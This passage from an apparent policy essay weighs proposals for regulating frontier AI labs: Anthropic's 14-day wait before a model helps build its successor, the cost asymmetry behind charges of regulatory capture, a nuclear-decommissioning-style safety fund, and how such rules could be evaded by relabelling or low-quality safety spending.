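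Anthropic has begun with a wait of 14 days, which Amodei said may get longer. He said that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) described the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 as a sign of investor pressure on AI companies. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the offer hopelessly inadequate. He assumed, optimistically, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, compared with 12 to 18 months for six waits of 60 to 90 days.

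Investors showed no sign of alarm. According to Michael Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, which also included a delay of at least six weeks to its next training run. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have judged that 14 days would cost very little.

A wait costs a company much less if its rivals have to wait too. Suppose Halden waits 75 days on its own. It loses $1 billion because its next model starts earning later, and another $3 billion because some customers switch to rivals whose models arrive first. If every rival waits as well, few customers have a reason to switch, and Halden loses only about $1 billion. It also keeps any lead it has, which allows a company to be careful in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Halden can still sell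 its new model during the wait, because the rule only restricts using that model to build the next one.

The rule would not reduce Halden's compute bills, though, so the same 75 days are harder for a lab that burns cash than for one with years of reserves. An American law also wouldn't bind Chinese developers, so the saving depends on how far behind they are.

This difference in cost helps explain the charge of regulatory capture, in which companies get rules that serve their own interests. Amodei (2026) acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic's support for regulation had already drawn this accusation. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the November proposals met with a "chilly reception" outside the company. Anthropic has more cash than any other standalone lab, so it could survive a long wait and pay for many audits. If audits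 and evaluators cost every developer $100 million a year, they would take about 0.15% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 20% for a developer with $500 million in annual revenue.

One reply is that the proposals apply to frontier companies, and that the leader gives up the most by waiting because it has the strongest model to use. Developers behind the frontier could use the time to catch up. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. The reply is convincing for the waiting period but weaker for audits, which don't cost less for smaller companies. Lawmakers could exempt small developers or pay for the audits from a levy on revenue. Anthropic's motives are harder to judge, because a company might ask for rules that bind its rivals whether it wanted to be careful or to burden them.

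### Money set aside in advance

The United States requires owners of nuclear reactors to show that they will have the money to dismantle them. Most owners pay into a trust fund outside their control while the reactor still brings in revenue. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets a minimum amount based on the reactor's type and size, adjusts it as costs rise, and restricts what the owner may withdraw. Owners report on their funds at least every two years.

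These funds can survive a company's financial troubles. The Californian utility PG&E filed for bankruptcy in 2001 and again in 2019, and the money for dismantling its Diablo Canyon reactors stayed in trust both times. But many funds hold shares, and after the 2008 crash the commission asked several owners how they would make up the funds' losses.

An AI equivalent could hold government bonds and prepaid compute. It should avoid shares in AI companies and chipmakers, which would lose value just when a lab was likely to need the fund. Labs could pay in when they raise money. If OpenAI had set aside 2% of the $122 billion that investors committed in March 2026, the fund would have received $2.4 billion. At the rate estimated earlier, two years of safety compute at Anthropic would cost roughly $3 billion, or a little over 1% of its cash.

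The fund could pay out in two situations. If a lab's cash fell below, say, six months of expenses, the fund would cover the salaries and compute of its safety researchers until the lab recovered or closed. If the lab went bankrupt, the fund would pay to monitor any models still in use and to guard or delete their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Bankruptcy is more like the nuclear case, because a failed lab, like a closed plant, leaves behind something dangerous that no longer earns enough to pay for its protection.

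Safety research is a harder case than reactor decommissioning because no one knows how much research a future model will need, whereas a reactor owner dismantles the plant once, at a cost engineers can estimate. A lab might also cut its own safety budget because it expects money from the fund. To discourage this, the fund could pay only if the lab had kept up its spending until the crisis began, and someone independent would have to decide whether it had.

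### How each rule could fail

A rule also has to work when a company tries to get round it, or follows it without much thought.

| Rule | In a funding crisis | If a company relabels its work | If a company spends badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of compute for safety | The share holds, but the amount shrinks with the company | Very vulnerable, since any product work called safety fills the quota | The company still complies |
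| Cap on capability research | Holds, and may bring in cash from customers | Vulnerable, though work that serves both purposes counts as capability research | Development still slows down |
| Wait of 60–90 days | Holds unless the regulator exempts struggling companies | Vulnerable, if the company can use the new model for "safety" research during the wait | The time passes with little gained |
| Required risk assessment | Holds, but a poor company may do the minimum | Less vulnerable, since the rule doesn't count spending | Outside testers may notice |
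| Fund held outside the company | Holds if the money is already there | Trustees have to check each claim | Trustees can stop paying |

Relabelling is a problem even when everyone is honest. Anthropic's 14-day wait covers research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", according to the passage Häggström quotes. During that time, a researcher could honestly use the new model to improve reward models for safety reasons, and the same work could make later models more capable. Similar disputes have arisen over nuclear decommissioning funds. In 2015 Vermont objected when regulators let the owner of the closed Vermont Yankee plant use its fund to manage spent fuel, which the rules don't count as decommissioning.

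Gan's results suggest that uncertainty about whether safety research advances capabilities matters more than uncertainty about how well the research works. Gan compared a regulator who has to fix the shares in advance with one who already knows what safety research will do. Fixing the shares early added at most 0.28 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe when safety work didn't advance capabilities, but could add up to 5.9 points when it might, even in the version where customers can use all the compute that research frees.

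Spending on poor safety work is harder to prevent, because an auditor can confirm that 25,000 chips ran safety experiments without knowing whether the experiments were any good. Airlines that spent more on maintenance did not clearly have fewer accidents, and a lab could fill a quota with repetitive tests that its models always pass. The random sample of projects that Larsen and Dean propose would at least let outside researchers see what a company was counting toward its quota. A regulator could go further and let companies meet part of the quota by giving compute to independent researchers, who have no product to launch and whose work others could check.
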